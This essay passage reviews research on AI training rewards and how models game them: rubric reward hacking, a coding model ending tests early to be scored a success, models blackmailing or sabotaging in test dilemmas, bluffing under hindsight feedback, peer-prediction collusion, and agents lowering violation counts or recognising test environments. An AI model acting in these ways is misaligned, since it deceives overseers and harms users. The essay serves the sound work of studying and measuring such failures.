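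Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write ten answers per prompt with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training makes the model write that way unprompted. It tracked the checkers' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking at about the point where those scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't detect omissions from the rubric, because it measures only how far the model has learned the rubric.

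Several groups worked on defences in 2026. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge. This let them see when a model began to exploit each bias and test an agent that searches training logs for that moment. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so that the list keeps changing. If the criteria have equal weights, however, an answer's average reward over many steps equals its score on the full list, so dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair defective criteria before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how to revise them during training in response to the model's errors. Both methods could catch omissions, but they depend on the rubric's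 author, usually another language model, to foresee or recognise new ways of exploiting the rubric.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite result, such as a correct final answer in mathematics or a passed test in programming. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a one-item rubric that a program can mark. Whoever writes the answer key or the tests sets the standard. Flattery can't change the result, because a program that checks whether the model's final number is 42 gives the same reward whether or not the model praised the question. Heavy formatting also stopped growing in the models that Wang, Du and colleagues studied once their developers switched to verifiable rewards.

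Models can still pass a check without doing the task. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a model can write code that recognises those lists and prints the expected results. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a coding model in training found a way to end the test program early, which the system recorded as a success. The model received the same reward as it would have for a correct solution, though it had not written a working one.

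Adding tests catches more faulty programs. If a faulty program has a 50% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes two tests 25% of the time and ten tests 0.1% of the time. The benefit is smaller when one author writes all the tests, because they tend to miss the same cases. Hidden tests, a sealed environment and a separate check that the program actually ran are ordinary engineering measures that make cheating harder. If one fails, it leaves evidence in the code, so the failure is much easier to investigate than a voter's reasons for liking a confident tone.

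*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a reward for the right final answer doesn't reflect the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound proof. Some developers therefore add rubrics that penalise false steps in the working, and in one project that the survey cites, rubrics and verifiable rewards together worked better than either alone. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models' test scores rose substantially even when the rewards were spurious, so a higher score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything.

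The larger limitation is that no program can mark a letter of condolence, a diagnosis from a vague description, or advice about a quarrel. Behaviour that verifiable rewards don't check can drift during training, as when OLMo 3 increasingly echoed users' opinions. Developers who rely heavily on these rewards may also put their effort into whatever a program can check, a distortion that Wang and Huang's model predicts for any partial measure.

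### Written principles and the case against preferences

Some developers write down how a model should act in open-ended situations. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. The model then goes through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge compares answers using the principles as instructions. The training signal is still a preference, but outsiders can read the instructions behind it.

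Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a philosophical argument for this kind of change. They reject the view that human values are, at bottom, preferences that an AI system should learn and satisfy. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A preference is a poor summary of a value. People form preferences from reasons, and the ranking that results doesn't record them.
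2. A person's values may not fit on one scale. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and moving abroad for work may find neither option better and also not regard them as equal, yet a single score forces one of those verdicts.
3. Nothing irrational follows from this, so developers have no good reason to build systems that treat people, or act themselves, as if they were maximising one consistent score.
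4. People's preferences conflict, and adding them up is not a fair or workable way to settle the conflict. A better target is a set of standards for the system's social role that the people affected could agree on despite their differences.

In the fasting-plan example, healthy users outvoted the ill users whom the plan could harm. If the chatbot is judged instead on its role of giving health information, a reasonable standard requires a warning, no matter how many users find it tiresome. Standards differ by role, so a maths tutor should sometimes withhold an answer that a student asks for, even though a calculator should give it.

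Agreeing on a standard also expresses a preference. But people who choose a rule for health chatbots don't yet know whether they will be healthy or ill when they use one, and they can argue about the reasons for the rule. Someone choosing between two finished answers thinks about one case, usually their own. The argument therefore best supports replacing preferences about answers with preferences about rules, which is a smaller change than abandoning preferences altogether.

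A harder objection is that developers currently write the standards, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate them. Some affected people, such as the other party in a personal dispute, will never use the product and are unlikely to be consulted. A company can also choose standards that suit its business and present them as professional ethics. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and roughly half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The project showed that a developer can consult the public and train a model on the outcome. But it relied on votes from a single country rather than negotiation among stakeholders, and Anthropic decided how to turn the votes into rules.

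Vague principles are easy to game because judges can interpret them in different ways. Two judges can apply "respect the user's autonomy" to a request for a crash diet and reach opposite verdicts, and a model in training will drift towards whichever interpretation its judge rewards. Detailed principles leave less room for interpretation, but they are more likely to miss cases that nobody foresaw.

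### Training on the principle or on the test

A written principle is useful only if the model follows it in situations that its training didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic. Their main test put a model in charge of a task in a fictional situation and gave it a tempting, unethical way to succeed, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

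The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations. The training had mainly made the test uninformative, so a developer who published the 1% figure would appear to have solved a problem that remained.

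Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The model itself isn't tempted and uses no tools. They achieved the same improvement on the test with only 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth of the data in the largest set of test-like examples, and got the best overall result on the broader audit. The most important step in preparing the conversations was having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

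The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Anthropic wrote the principles, generated the training data with its own model and ran the audits, so it answered all three questions about this standard itself. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Their results give anyone reading a safety score a reason to ask whether the developer trained on cases resembling the test. If it did, a score near zero is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A developer could game the broader audit in the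 same way by training on it.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A judge can apply the right standard and still be wrong because the consequences of an answer aren't visible yet. For example, someone who asks a shopping assistant whether a cable fits their laptop will be pleased with a confident but wrong yes until the cable arrives and doesn't fit. Hindsight feedback means collecting the rating after the user has seen the outcome, so the user still sets the standard but knows more when applying it.

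Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) uses a language model to simulate them. The judge reads what probably happened after the user followed the advice before rating it. In simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, training on these ratings produced more helpful and more truthful assistants than training on immediate ones, and human evaluators also found an improvement. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that immediate feedback depends on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, which the assistant can influence. A persuasive answer has less effect on the rating when the user has already seen the outcome.

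An assistant can still gain approval by bluffing when users judge its answers in hindsight. Suppose it doesn't know whether the cable fits. A confident yes wins immediate approval from 90% of users, and an honest "I'm not sure, check the port" from 50%. If users withdraw their approval of the confident answer whenever it turns out wrong, and the guess is right half the time, its later approval falls to 45%, below the honest answer's 50%. If the guess is right 60% of the time, its later approval is 54%, and bluffing scores higher again. To discourage bluffing, the scoring has to penalize a wrong guess more than a missed thumbs-up, since a wasted purchase is worse for the user.

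An assistant could also learn to give advice that causes harm only much later, or harm that can't be traced back to the advice. A buyer notices a bad cable within a week, but a saver may need thirty years to notice a poor pension plan, and even then can't see what the alternative would have earned. Simulation shortens the wait, but a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the assistant will predict good results from bad advice.

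### Rewarding informative answers without an answer key

Peer prediction scores answers without a verdict, so no judge has to know the truth or like the answer. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what someone else, asked separately, will report. Economists developed it in the 2000s for surveys in which nobody knows the right answers, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described the basic method in 2005.

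Suppose two models each read a long contract and report whether it allows early termination. Either answer is equally likely in advance, and each model reads the contract correctly 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The first model's score is

ln(probability of the second model's answer, given the first's / probability of that answer in advance)

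When the two agree, the score is ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31. When they disagree, it is ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. The average results for the first model are:

| What the first model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | +0.07 |
| Gives a vague answer that fits either case | 0 |
| Always says yes | −0.07 |

A long, confident and empty answer scores nothing, because it doesn't help predict anything. Honesty gives a small advantage on each question, which adds up over many questions.

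Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful, and restored most of its lost truthfulness by training it with peer prediction scores, even though the model that computed the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. If this holds outside these experiments, it could help people supervise systems that know more than their judges, where votes are least reliable.

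The obvious attack is collusion. If both models base their answer on something irrelevant, such as whether the contract's title has an even number of letters, they always agree and score 0.31, more than four times the honest average. They can do this without communicating. Blumer and colleagues found that models trained on the same text already share arbitrary preferences, and such models may also share false beliefs. Peer prediction would reward those beliefs as if they were knowledge. It works best when the peers' mistakes have different causes, but such peers are hard to find among today's leading models. It also rewards information rather than usefulness, so it can't show whether an accurate answer was the one the user needed.

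### Counting what agents do

Developers increasingly build models that edit files, run commands or search the web, and a judge can assess what such an agent did instead of how its answer reads. In October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. According to Arena's changelog, the index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Deleting files without permission is an example of an unauthorised action. False attribution means crediting a source with something that didn't come from it, and deceptive completion includes claiming to have run checks that were never run.

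GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. This is encouraging because the sessions are ordinary work, not fictional dilemmas. In one week around the launch of its agent service in June, Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks, mostly coding, research, planning and image or video work. Agents used at least one tool in three quarters of the sessions and ran commands on a computer in 41%, so they had many chances to do damage.

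Each model has an average of about 3,300 sessions. If 1% of a model's sessions contained misconduct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so the index can separate careful models from careless ones but not the top models from each other. Rare disasters are even harder to measure, because a model that destroys someone's work once in 10,000 sessions would most likely show no cases.

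Arena chose the three kinds of misconduct, but whether an action was unauthorised depends on what the user wanted, and users are often vague. An agent told to "clean up this folder" may reasonably delete something the user wanted to keep. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate project, handles such cases by having an LLM judge use a rubric to flag whether each session contains the behaviour, whether it is a "tough call" and whether it is severe. A case is severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. A count of severe cases is much harder to dispute than a count of everything that looks wrong.

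"Deceptive" is also open to interpretation. An agent that misreads a log and reports that the tests passed has made a false statement without trying to deceive anyone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, distinguishes ordinary errors from strategic actions that serve a model's goal. Both harm the user equally, so a count can fairly include both, but only strategic actions suggest that the model would behave worse when it had more to gain.

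A developer could lower the violation count without improving conduct by training an agent to ask permission before every step, which shifts responsibility to a user who soon clicks "yes" without reading. It could also train the agent to describe its work vaguely, since an agent that doesn't mention tests can't falsely claim to have run them, much as an answer without factual claims can't lose on Arena's factuality ranking. Stopping early also lowers the count. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being a violation, 2% of sessions with 20 actions will contain one, compared with 0.5% of sessions with five actions. An agent that gives up after five actions would therefore appear four times safer per session, even though it is no more careful in each action. Counting violations per action and reporting how many tasks each agent finished would expose this.

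An agent might also learn to recognise Arena's environment and behave better there. Tests in other settings would help detect this, as would tests of behaviour that the index doesn't count. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 staged scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to accepting correction, and found that a model that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. A model trained only on Arena's three categories would probably break that pattern by ranking high on the index without a matching improvement in other behaviours.
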